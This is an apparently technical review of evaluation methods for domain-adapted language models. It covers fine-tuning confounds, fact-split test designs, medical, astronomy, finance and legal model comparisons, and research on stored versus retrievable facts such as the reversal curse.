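Fine-tuning does not make the two models equally familiar with a field's language. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to answer with a letter, but they contain only a tiny part of the field's vocabulary. An adapted model trained on hundreds of millions of tokens of biomedical prose will still be better at telling which name in a sentence is a chemical and which is a protein. This ability is useful, but it is different from knowing what the chemical does.

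Domain training can also give the model a better starting point, so it learns the task from fewer examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models both start at 50% on a task and would both reach 80% with unlimited training examples. The adapted model closes half the remaining gap to 80% with every 1,000 examples, while the base model needs 2,000 to do the same.

| Labelled examples | Base model | Adapted model | Gain |
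|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 79.1% | 80.0% | 0.9 |

A tester who stopped at 2,000 examples would report a large gain, even though the models differ only in how fast they learn the task. If the tester repeats the comparison with more examples and the gain shrinks towards zero, it was mostly a difference in learning speed.

The problem is worse when the base model has barely begun to learn the task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, older models scored near chance on MMLU unless they had been trained with about as much compute as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell to about the compute of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. They estimate that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model would still score near chance after 6,400 questions, but not after 16,000. Fine-tuning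 on a small set of labelled examples may therefore lift one of two similar models above chance but not the other, and the resulting gap would be weak evidence of what either model knows.

Finally, the labelled examples can themselves teach facts. Shi and colleagues' models learned thousands of new facts from questions and answers, without a domain corpus. If the fine-tuning set covers the same facts as the test, both models can learn the answers from it, which would hide a real advantage of the adapted model. This overlap could also create a false advantage if the adapted model learns faster from the examples because the terms are already familiar.

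### When text from another field also helps

One way to check for several of these effects is to adapt a model to a different field and see whether it also improves. In *DoMIX*, Kim, Kang and Moon (2025) adapted RoBERTa separately to six collections: restaurant reviews, phone reviews, camera reviews, and papers on computational linguistics, artificial intelligence and biomedicine. They then fine-tuned each model on six classification tasks, one from each field.

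On the artificial intelligence, phone and biomedical tasks, the matching corpus did not work best, and text from other fields also helped. If the field's own facts were responsible for the gains, the matching corpus should have worked best on every task. Training on it raised the average score over the six tasks from 80.6 to 81.4, but lowered accuracy on the phone task from 86.3% to 85.2%. The phone task had only 239 training examples, though the researchers averaged each result over ten runs.

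Kim and colleagues concluded that it is often unclear in advance which field's text will help with a task, so they built a method that combines the models' added weights and sets how much to use each during fine-tuning. The result also matters for judging what a model has learned, because facts about phones can't explain a gain on the phone task if text about something else produces the same gain. Better handling of customer reviews, or a better starting point for fine-tuning, could explain both gains.

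Some of the six fields are related, however. Phone and camera reviews resemble each other, and papers on computational linguistics share style and content with papers on artificial intelligence. In the 2020 study, Gururangan and colleagues chose distant fields as controls, and training on them lowered most of the scores. Researchers therefore have to choose a control field with some care. Product reviews are too easy a comparison for a model trained on medical abstracts, because they differ in style as well as in facts. Abstracts from chemistry or veterinary science would be a fairer test. Even a good control field can only show that something specific to the medical corpus helped, and that might be its vocabulary rather than its facts.

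### Splitting the questions by fact

A better design separates the facts that a model practises on from the facts in the test. It works like this:

1. The tester lists facts that the domain corpus states and writes several questions about each.
2. A program assigns each fact at random to a practice group or a test group, and all the questions about that fact go with it.
3. Both models train on the practice questions and their answers.
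4. Both models answer the test questions, closed-book. The facts they need appear in the domain corpus but not in the fine-tuning set.

Splitting individual questions at random is not enough, because the same fact can appear in both the fine-tuning set and the test set. If "What reverses dabigatran?" is in the fine-tuning set and "Idarucizumab is the antidote to which drug?" is in the test set, a model could answer the second question from what it learned during fine-tuning.

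With this design, the model could still score higher by guessing better, so the tester needs a third group of held-out facts that resemble the test facts but appear in neither the corpus nor the fine-tuning set. The following results are invented and assume 600 questions per group, one per fact.

| Facts | In the domain corpus | In the fine-tuning set | Base model | Adapted model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
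| Practice | Yes | Yes | 88% | 93% | 5 |
| Test | Yes | No | 30% | 42% | 12 |
| Held-out | No | No | 30% | 35% | 5 |

The practice row is nearly useless because both models have just trained on the answers. The adapted model gained 12 points on the test facts, but it also gained 5 points on facts it had never read. Those 5 points must come from something like familiarity with drug names. The best estimate of the effect of reading the facts is therefore 12 − 5 = 7 points.

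How certain is the 7? Suppose that in both groups, exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions. The standard error is then

√[(0.20 − 0.12²)/600 + (0.20 − 0.05²)/600] ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points

The true effect is plausibly between 2 and 12 points. Measuring a 2-point effect with a standard error of 0.7 points would require about 8,000 questions in each group.

The practice questions can come from outside the domain corpus. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the newer models' advantage on MMLU using practice questions from other benchmarks, and concluded that practice data must resemble the test's form more than its content. A tester could therefore teach both models the format with geography questions and then ask about drugs, which would make it much easier to keep the tested facts out of the fine-tuning set.

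### Practising on facts the model does not know

Research on false answers gives another reason why the choice of practice facts matters. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the labelled examples contain facts that are new to the model. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and closed-book questions made from Wikidata facts, such as where a place is or who founded a company.

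To find out which facts the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable token and 16 more generated with some randomness. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, and 36% of the facts were unknown. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the fine-tuned models on other facts.

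The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples barely affected accuracy. With longer training, the model learned them too, and began to give false answers to questions it could previously answer. After 50 passes over a set of only unknown facts, accuracy on new questions was 25.8%, down from 37.5% at the peak. On questions the original model had always answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

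A simple equation described the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

*K* is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer during training, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. Learning the unknown examples hurt the model about as much as learning the known ones helped it. It also did some harm, though less, on kinds of fact that were not in the fine-tuning set.

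This creates a problem for comparing a base model with an adapted one, because the same labelled examples may contain more unknown facts for the base model. Suppose that the practice questions come from the domain corpus, that the base model knows half of the answers and the adapted model 60%, and that both train until they have learned every example. If the equation held for both, the adapted model would score higher by

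0.10 × (7.3 + 8.3) ≈ 1.6 points

on test facts that the two models had known equally well. The coefficients come from one model and one set of questions, so the figure is only a rough guide. But the average fine-tuning gains in the 2023 experiment were between 1.0 and 3.4 points, so a bias of this size would matter. A tester can avoid most of it by using practice facts that both models already know and by stopping when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks.

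Results also depend somewhat on which known facts are used for fine-tuning. PaLM 2-S scored 43.6% after fine-tuning on facts it had sometimes answered correctly, but 40.5% after fine-tuning only on those it had always answered correctly. Fine-tuning on the less certain facts evidently helped it answer questions about similar facts in the test.

The model answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, whichever set it was fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning on some facts therefore taught it almost no others, which supports using separate facts for fine-tuning and testing. Apart from lucky guesses, a correct answer to a test question is good evidence that the model had the fact before fine-tuning.

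Gekhman and colleagues interpret their results to mean that models gain most of their facts in pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts. That seems right for short fine-tuning runs, but Shi and colleagues' experiments show that fine-tuning can also teach facts, though slowly.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two later findings from other groups about how the false answers arise. When a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, it tends to imitate the answers that went with unknown examples in its fine-tuning data. Names it has newly learned as answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts. Both effects would probably be stronger in a base model whose first exposure to the field's facts was during fine-tuning.

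### Known facts that a fine-tuned model still misses

A fine-tuned score can also understate how many facts a model stores. In *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pre-trained Language Models*, Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023) built tasks only from facts each model already held, so missing knowledge could not explain a wrong answer.

They began with the 34,000 facts in the LAMA probe. For each of four models with about 125 million parameters, they kept the facts that the model completed correctly without fine-tuning, which were between 34% and 47% of the total. They turned each fact into a search task. For example, when asked where Barack Obama graduated from, the model had to pick the statement that he graduated from Harvard over statements with a different person, university or relation. The researchers trained each model on this task with 60% of its known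 facts and tested it on the other 40%.

The models chose the right statement only 78 to 82% of the time. BERT, for example, held 47% of the facts but could use only about 37% of all the facts in the task (0.47 × 0.78). Adding more wrong statements to the practice data did not help. In tests of models with up to 13 billion parameters, the larger ones held more facts but did not use a larger share of the facts they held.

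The test was demanding, because the right statement had to beat several hundred others. Some of the "known" facts may also have been good guesses, since guessing common answers can score well on LAMA and the prompts had been tuned on examples. Both the demanding test and the guesses would make the gap look larger than it is. The figure of about 20% also can't be assumed to hold for current models, which are far larger. But the experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning on a task does not guarantee that a model will use every relevant fact it has.

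Accuracy fell sharply when the practice and test facts involved different relations, such as birthplaces in practice and employers in the test. Teaching the format with geography questions can't leak facts about drugs but, given this result, may also fail to teach the model to use the drug facts it has. A reasonable compromise is to practise on well-known antidotes that both models can already name, and test on obscure ones that only the domain corpus mentions.

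The form of the question also matters. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when individual facts became retrievable during pre-training, using six kinds of question. When a model could already retrieve a fact through another kind of question, it could also retrieve it by the expected point in training through multiple choice in 72.3% of cases, through open questions in 49.7%, and through sentence completion in 31.9%. Fine-tuning two models on multiple-choice questions could therefore show a gain that the same comparison with open questions would miss. A gain of zero on either is weak evidence that the domain training stored nothing.

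## Medical models compared with the models they were built from

To show that training on medical text improved a model, a developer has to compare the model before and after that training. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, checked the publications behind nine medical model releases. Six reported such a comparison, and none tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

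They then made the comparisons themselves, for ten medical language models and two vision-language models, which take images as well as text. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), covered seven of the language models and used only prompting. The later version added fine-tuning and questions about hospital notes.

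### What counts as a win

Each medical model has the same size and architecture as its base model. The language models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Only Meditron-70B, Meditron-7B, BioMistral-7B and BioMedGPT-LM-7B clearly trained on raw text alone. All four trained on PubMed articles, and the Meditron models also trained on clinical guidelines. Clinical-Camel-70B trained on chat transcripts, 20,000 articles and 4,000 exam questions. The three Med42 models trained largely on question sets, flashcards and conversations. The training data for the two OpenBioLLM models has not been disclosed.

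For each pair of models and each set of questions, the comparison went like this:

1. A program generated ten prompt layouts, added a default one, and drew ten sets of three solved examples. It tried all 110 combinations on each model, using up to 500 validation questions, and kept the best one for that model. For zero-shot prompts, it chose only the layout.
2. Both models answered the test questions, each with its own best prompt. The grader required an exact match and marked ambiguous answers wrong.
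3. Each question scored +1 if only the medical model was right, −1 if only the base model was right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the difference in accuracy.
4. The program drew a new set of questions of the same size from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference. It did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval, a method called the bootstrap.

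The medical model wins if the whole interval is above zero, loses if the whole interval is below zero, and ties if the interval includes zero.

Two models can tie even when one is better, because a small test detects only large differences. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions, the medical model would need a lead of about 9 points to win on the medical genetics test, which has 100 questions, but only 1.4 points on MedMCQA, which has 4,183.

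### Losses when prompted, wins after fine-tuning

The percentages below are from the study, and the number of comparisons follows from the models and question sets it used.

| Questions | Test | Comparisons | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Zero-shot | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | After fine-tuning | 26 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
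| Clinical notes | Zero-shot | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes | After fine-tuning | 75 | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |
| Medical images | Zero-shot | 16 | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Medical images | After fine-tuning | 6 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |

As in 2023, the adapted language models often did worse than their base models on medical knowledge when prompted, but better after fine-tuning. These rows omit the Med42 models because those models had already been trained on the question sets.

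The average gain after fine-tuning was only 1.6 points, but the wins are unlikely to be luck. The medical models won 14 of the 26 comparisons. If the paired models were equally good, they would win about 2.5% by chance, or fewer than one of the 26. However, the intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between fine-tuning runs.

However, the rise in the win rate from 9.0% to 53.8% exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning, because the question sets also changed. Nine of the 13 sets used for prompting were MMLU subjects with 100 to 310 test questions each. Jeong and colleagues left these out of fine-tuning because each has only five training examples. The remaining four sets are larger, so a small lead could count as a win. But larger tests also make small deficits easier to detect, and the medical models had no losses.

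On clinical notes, two medical models did better than their base model, Llama-2-70B, when prompted but not after fine-tuning. Clinical-Camel-70B won seven of eight zero-shot comparisons and Med42-v1-70B won six, together 13 of the 21 wins. After fine-tuning, each tied with Llama-2-70B on all eight sets. Both medical models had trained on conversations, while Llama-2-70B had no instruction tuning, so their earlier advantage probably came from handling requests better. Limiting the answers to the option letters did not remove Clinical-Camel's advantage, so Llama-2-70B's problem was not only that it wrote answers in the wrong form.

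The image results are weak evidence either way, because five of the eight image sets had only 25 test questions each. On a test that small, a model would need a lead of about 18 points to count as the winner.

### How the choice of prompt can create a gain

Jeong and colleagues repeated the analysis in a way that favoured the medical models. They chose the best prompt for the medical model, gave the same prompt to the base model, and counted any higher score as a win. The medical models' zero-shot win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on medical knowledge, from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes, and from 6.3% to 62.5% on images.

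Part of this rise comes from no longer counting any results as ties. If any difference counts as a win, two equally good models would each win about half the time, so 74.2% should be compared with 50%, not zero. For LLaVA-Med, one of the vision-language models, ignoring uncertainty alone raised the win rate with three examples in the prompt from 12.5% to 62.5%, when prompts were chosen fairly.

The prompt also had a large effect. With confidence intervals still taken into account, using Clinical-Camel's best prompts for both models changed its record against Llama-2-70B on medical knowledge from no wins and four losses in 11 comparisons to six wins and no losses. On one set of questions, the layout chosen for Clinical-Camel put the word "Question" between asterisks, followed by an equals sign, while the one chosen for Llama-2-70B used hash marks and a colon. Both prompts gave the same instruction,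 although their solved examples could differ.

Restricting answers to letters (constrained decoding) does not prevent this. The same two changes to the method still raised the win rate on medical knowledge from 16.9% to 68.0%.

Choosing a prompt for each model separately is fairer, but it has weaknesses too. The MMLU subjects have only 11 to 33 validation questions, far too few to find the best of 110 combinations reliably. Jeong and colleagues also kept the recommended layout for medical models that came with one, such as BioMistral, but searched for the best layout for their base models, which gave the base models a slight advantage. This can't have mattered much for BioMistral, which had the best record of the seven medical models on knowledge questions.

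### BioMedGPT-LM-7B

Prompting and fine-tuning results differed most for BioMedGPT-LM-7B. Its developers took Llama-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-tuned assistant, and continued its training on PubMed articles. The resulting model did significantly worse than the original assistant in 11 of 13 zero-shot comparisons of medical knowledge. After fine-tuning, it did better in three of four comparisons and tied in the fourth.

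When the decoder allowed only the option letters, the model lost one comparison instead of 11, won one and tied 11, so most of the deficit must have come from how it wrote its answers. It lost all eight zero-shot comparisons on clinical notes, where Jeong and colleagues saw it refuse to answer or produce irrelevant text. They attribute this partly to the lack of published instructions for prompting it.

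If the articles had taught the medical model many new facts, we might expect it to have more than one win once the format problem was gone. But the ties don't rule out a small increase in knowledge, because a gain of one or two points would be too small to detect on most of these tests.

The other models trained only on raw text had a similar but weaker pattern. These counts, calculated from the published percentages, combine the medical knowledge results of all four models.

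| Test | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, free answers | 4 | 28 | 20 |
| Zero-shot, letters only | 12 | 36 | 4 |
| Three examples, free answers | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Three examples, letters only | 5 | 42 | 5 |
| After fine-tuning | 11 | 5 | 0 |

Restricting the answers to letters removed most of the losses, with or without examples. It also produced 12 zero-shot wins, but some of these probably came from recognising what the question required rather than from new facts. An advantage in knowledge should persist when both models see three solved examples, and with those examples the wins and losses were equal.

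Answer format doesn't explain every loss in the study. OpenBioLLM-8B lost seven of 13 zero-shot comparisons when it could answer freely, and still lost six when its answers were restricted to option letters. Its training may have damaged its knowledge or its ability to choose between options, but its training data is undisclosed, so we can't tell which kind of text was responsible.

### Had the base models already read PubMed?

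Blocked answers can explain why the medical models lost, but not why the gains were so small after fine-tuning. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models already had much of the knowledge. Nearly all the medical models used PubMed as their main source, and large open collections for general pre-training, such as the Pile and S2ORC, often include its text. Training on the same articles again might improve recall of some rare facts, but it would add few new ones.

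This is plausible, but Jeong and colleagues did not measure the overlap, and the developers of these base models have not published full lists of their training data. Newer base models have generally been trained on more text, so if this explanation is right, they should gain less from medical training. After fine-tuning, the OpenBioLLM models, built from Llama 3, won three of eight comparisons, while medical models built from Llama 2 won nine of 14. This is indirect support, and it is weak because the two groups also differ in their medical training data.

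Jeong and colleagues interpret the fine-tuning gains as a sign that medical text gives a model a better starting point for learning the task. The model might have stored facts from the text, or it might learn faster from the labelled examples. Faster learning seems a less likely explanation on MedMCQA than on a small dataset, because both models had about 146,000 training questions. However, nobody separated the facts in the training questions from those in the test, so the adapted models could still have learned more of the tested facts during fine-tuning.

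The type of question is better evidence that facts contributed. In 2023, nearly all of the biomedical fine-tuning gain came from a task that supplied the text. Here the gains appeared on a group of tests made up mostly of closed-book exam questions, and largely disappeared on clinical notes, where the model is given the relevant text. This contrast is weakened because both the medical and the base models did well on the notes after fine-tuning, which left limited room for improvement, and because notes look very different from journal articles. The medical models probably stored some additional facts, enough to add perhaps a point or two on exam questions.

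The study could have missed larger gains for two reasons. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned the language models only with low-rank adaptation, and training all the weights might have given different results. They also used only questions with fixed options, which can't show whether medical training helps a model advise a patient or write discharge instructions.

### Other medical comparisons

Earlier medical models made larger gains over weaker base models. In *M-QALM*, Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues (2024) tested models on 16 multiple-choice question sets. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 1 scored 31.9%, barely above the 27.7% expected from guessing, while two medical versions of it scored 42.8% and 48.8%. A 13-billion-parameter version trained on biomedical text before instruction tuning scored 53.7%, against 44.1% for its base model. But the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, which was instruction-tuned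 but not adapted to medicine, scored 56.5%. The LLaMA 1 base models had no instruction tuning, so practice at answering questions could explain much of the medical models' gains.

In two more recent comparisons, medical models also outscored the models they were built from, but their training involved more than raw text. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B the same 1,273 licensing-exam questions with the same prompt template. MedGemma scored 53.3%, 6.8 points higher than Gemma. MedGemma was trained on text-only medical data through distillation, not continued pre-training, so this gain is not evidence for DAPT. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports relative gains of about 17% for MedGemma-4B and 20% for another medical model, BioMed-R1-8B. However,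 Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average in its tests.

The best evidence that medical DAPT can help comes from training on German text. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, selected 7.3 million medical documents from the German web and trained three instruction-tuned models on them for two passes. These are the models' average accuracies on four German medical tests, with one solved example in each prompt.

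| Base model | Before | After | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The standard errors in the last column treat the two scores in each pair as independent, which probably makes them too large because both models answered the same questions. Even with these errors, the two smaller models improved by more than chance would explain, but the largest may be no better than the model it was built from.

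The base models had probably read much less medical text in German than in English, so they would have had more to learn. The smaller gain for the strongest model fits this explanation. Some of the improvement could come from learning better German, although Doll and colleagues report that a comparison with an unfiltered corpus confirmed the value of the medical text. None of the tests matched questions to facts in the corpus.

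The gains did not carry over reliably to open-ended answers. In the later study of eight Qwen models, Doll and colleagues also used an AI-based grader to score replies to 180 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Only two of the adapted models scored higher than their originals, the two with the clearest gains on multiple-choice questions. This suggests that the other six had gained little knowledge that showed in their advice, although most of the conversations were machine translations and the grader may miss errors that a doctor would notice.

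### Astronomy, finance and law

A disagreement much like BioMedGPT's appeared in astronomy. *AstroMLab 2* (Pan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared three Llama models with versions trained on the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of astronomy papers. It used 4,425 multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from astronomy review articles. One test, run before any instruction tuning, took the most probable option letter as the model's answer. In another, an instruction-tuned version of each model wrote out its reasoning and an answer.

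| Base model | Most probable letter: base → adapted | Written answer: base → adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.3 → 44.3 | 50.3 → 41.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.0 → 71.9 | 72.9 → 61.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 73.9 → 76.0 | 70.7 → 64.7 |

The first test is the fairer comparison. For the second, Pan and colleagues had to do their own instruction tuning of the astronomy models, using about 30,000 conversations, of which only a third were about astronomy. The second test's scores therefore reflect differences between their instruction tuning and Meta's, as well as the effect of training on the papers.

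The 70-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points on the first test and lost 6.0 on the second. When Pan and colleagues scored the instruction-tuned versions by their most probable letter, the astronomy model led again, by 75.4% to 71.4%. It had evidently kept its advantage, but the advantage did not appear when it wrote full answers. Unreadable answers are an unlikely cause of the lower score, because GPT-4o interpreted those that the grading program could not parse. With this many questions, the 2.1-point gain is probably more than noise, but training on the same papers did not help the 8-billion-parameter model and made the smallest one worse.

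A successor, *AstroMLab 3* (2024), reports the first verified improvement by a specialised astronomy model, which has 8 billion parameters. Its training combined continued pre-training with further instruction tuning, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from training on papers.

In finance, Okochi, Sim and Okada (2026) came closer to a clean measure of a fine-tuning gain in *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs*. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b with and without continued training on Japanese financial text, using the same 9.5 billion tokens of instructions for all four models. The continued training raised the average score on five tests from 70.7 to 71.8 for Qwen and from 69.6 to 72.5 for gpt-oss.

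Most of both gains came from one test, an exam for financial planners, on which Qwen gained 5.0 points and gpt-oss 10.1. Luck is a less likely explanation because both models improved there, and the exam may cover facts in the corpus. But Okochi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also found that Qwen without the financial text often repeated itself or ignored the required answer format, so part of its lower score was probably not due to a lack of knowledge.

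The evidence from law is weaker. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Taiwanese model on roughly 100 billion tokens, mostly Taiwanese and German legal text, and then on instructions that included legal tasks. On the bar exam, which had 662 four-option questions, the base model scored 24.9%, about what guessing would give. The better of the further-trained versions scored 28.6%, a gain small enough to be random variation. On a second set of legal questions, that version and the base model both scored 33.5%. Meta's general Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 38.8% on both sets.

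*The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Models that continued training on legal text had lower perplexity on held-out legal tests than models that continued on general text, and larger legal models needed less training than smaller ones to reach their best result. The general-text models are a useful control for the effect of extra training, but lower perplexity is weak evidence that a model would answer more bar exam questions correctly.

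## Why a stored fact may not come out when asked

An adapted model may score no better than its base model on an exam because it stored the tested facts in a form it can't retrieve when asked the exam questions. Medical and legal text is poorly suited to testing this because the base model may already know much of it, so some researchers use invented facts instead.

### A hundred thousand invented people

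Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A sixth fact, the city where the person works, follows from the employer. Each biography states the six facts in six sentences, and the person's full name appears only in the first. The experiment had three steps:

1. A model with 124 million parameters trained from scratch on all the biographies, for 540 passes. By the end it predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy.
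2. The researchers fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. They asked the same six questions about the other half. The model had read these people's biographies but no questions about them. Only an exact match counted as correct.

The model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. It got 33% of the birth dates, which came straight after the name, and averaged about 5% on the other five facts. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes, whether the researchers fine-tuned all its weights or used low-rank adaptation.

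They then changed only the training text.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Paraphrasing alone raised the score from 9.7% to only 41%. Changing the order of the facts mattered at least as much in reaching 96.6%, though people often attribute the whole rise to paraphrasing.

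### Why a model can recite a text and fail a question about it

When the model trains on the sentence about Anya Forger's employer, it has already seen the four facts before it. The loss rewards a high value of

*p*(employer | name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study)

but the question requires a high value of

*p*(employer | name)

A model can predict a person's employer accurately in the training text but fail to give it when asked about that person by name. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, there are 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so fewer than one person in a hundred shares both with anyone else. The model can therefore learn that whoever was born on a particular date in a particular city works at Meta, and predict the employer perfectly without connecting it to the name. If the order of the facts varies, the employer sometimes comes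 first, and the model then has only the name to predict it from.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation by training linear classifiers on the model's hidden states, much as Gekhman and colleagues did in *Inside-Out*. One set of classifiers predicted each fact from successive points in the biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, accuracy on the employer stayed near 2%, about chance, until the word just before the employer's name, where it rose to almost 100%. When it had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% before the text had stated any of the six facts. Other classifiers received only the person's name, and their accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions. The model had linked the facts to the person's name when the training text varied, but to the surrounding sentences when the same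 text was repeated.

By the time a medical abstract names idarucizumab, it may have mentioned dabigatran, a dose, a clotting test and the number of bleeding patients. A model could learn to produce the name idarucizumab from that combination of details and still fail to produce it when a doctor mentions only dabigatran.

This means that fine-tuning gains can badly understate what a model has stored. A probe that had the 9.7% model complete the original biographies would score it at nearly 100%, while its fine-tuned score would suggest that it had learned almost nothing.

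The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for domain-adaptive pre-training, because its model had read nothing except biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 other people, whom they called celebrities. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. When a language model wrote the biographies in a more natural style, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text instead of the celebrity biographies did not help, so the extra material had to resemble the biographies.

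A base model whose training data described thousands of drugs in many kinds of sentence may therefore associate a new fact with a new drug's name after training on the fact in only one form. We should expect this to fail more often with documents unlike anything in the base model's training data, such as a company's internal manuals.

Adding questions to the training text also helped. When the model trained on all the biographies together with questions about half of the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. This gives some support for mixing exercises into a domain corpus, as Cheng and colleagues did, but questions made up 80% of the entries in the biography experiment.

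### Learning "A is B" but not "B is A"

The order in which training text states a fact also limits which questions a model can answer about it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their experiment, they fine-tuned models on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as one that names Daphne Barrington and then says which film she directed. When given the film, the models were no more likely to produce her name than a random one.

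In a companion part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found the same failure in models that had learned the facts thoroughly. They gave the models all six facts about a person and asked only for the first name. Accuracy was near zero, even when the training text included five varied biographies per person and reversed questions about other people. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some facts before the name. They found a similar asymmetry in GPT-4, which could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous sentence only 0.8%.

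Next-word training explains much of this, because it trains a model only to predict the later item from the earlier one. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained to fill in missing stretches of text, got about 80% on one reversed task where Llama got 0%. A modified training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. Allen-Zhu and Li are more pessimistic about models that read in both directions, because their BERT-like model had trouble with many facts even in the forward direction.

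In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) propose training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact. A developer can also rewrite important sentences so that each item comes first in some versions. In either case, the test needs questions in both directions, because having the model only complete the original sentence would miss a failure to recall the fact in reverse, which is the failure that matters to a doctor.

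### A definition of stored and accessible facts

The same gap exists in the strongest commercial models, though in a milder form. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google and the Technion define it in a way that doesn't require access to a model's weights. They ask each question eight times, and another model marks the responses. The grade of a question *q* is

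*g*(*q*) = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

A fact is encoded, meaning stored, if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that resemble the training text. One prompt is a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer, and the other is the same passage with its last sentence turned into a question. A fact is known, meaning accessible by a strict standard, if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four questions asked without the passage. Two of these ask for the item that comes later in the passage and two for the item that comes earlier, and the two questions in each pair are worded differently.

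Thirteen models were tested on WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts. The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them.

Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because a model needs one success in two tries to encode a fact but four in four to know it. Suppose that it passes any question with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others:

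encoded: 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known: 0.9⁴ = 66%

The model would show a 33-point gap even though it was equally good at every question. Real results are less extreme because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. A gap also remains under a looser standard. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when scored on forward questions alone, and 74% when scored on reversed questions.

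Rare facts were harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. When the models could choose from a list of options, they answered reversed questions at least as well as forward ones, so they had evidently stored some link in both directions.

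Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording, which seems to contradict the experiment with invented people. The results probably differ because the web restates Wikipedia's facts in many forms, so a large model has already trained on the kind of varied text that Allen-Zhu and Li had to supply. A fact that appears in a single product manual has not been restated in this way.

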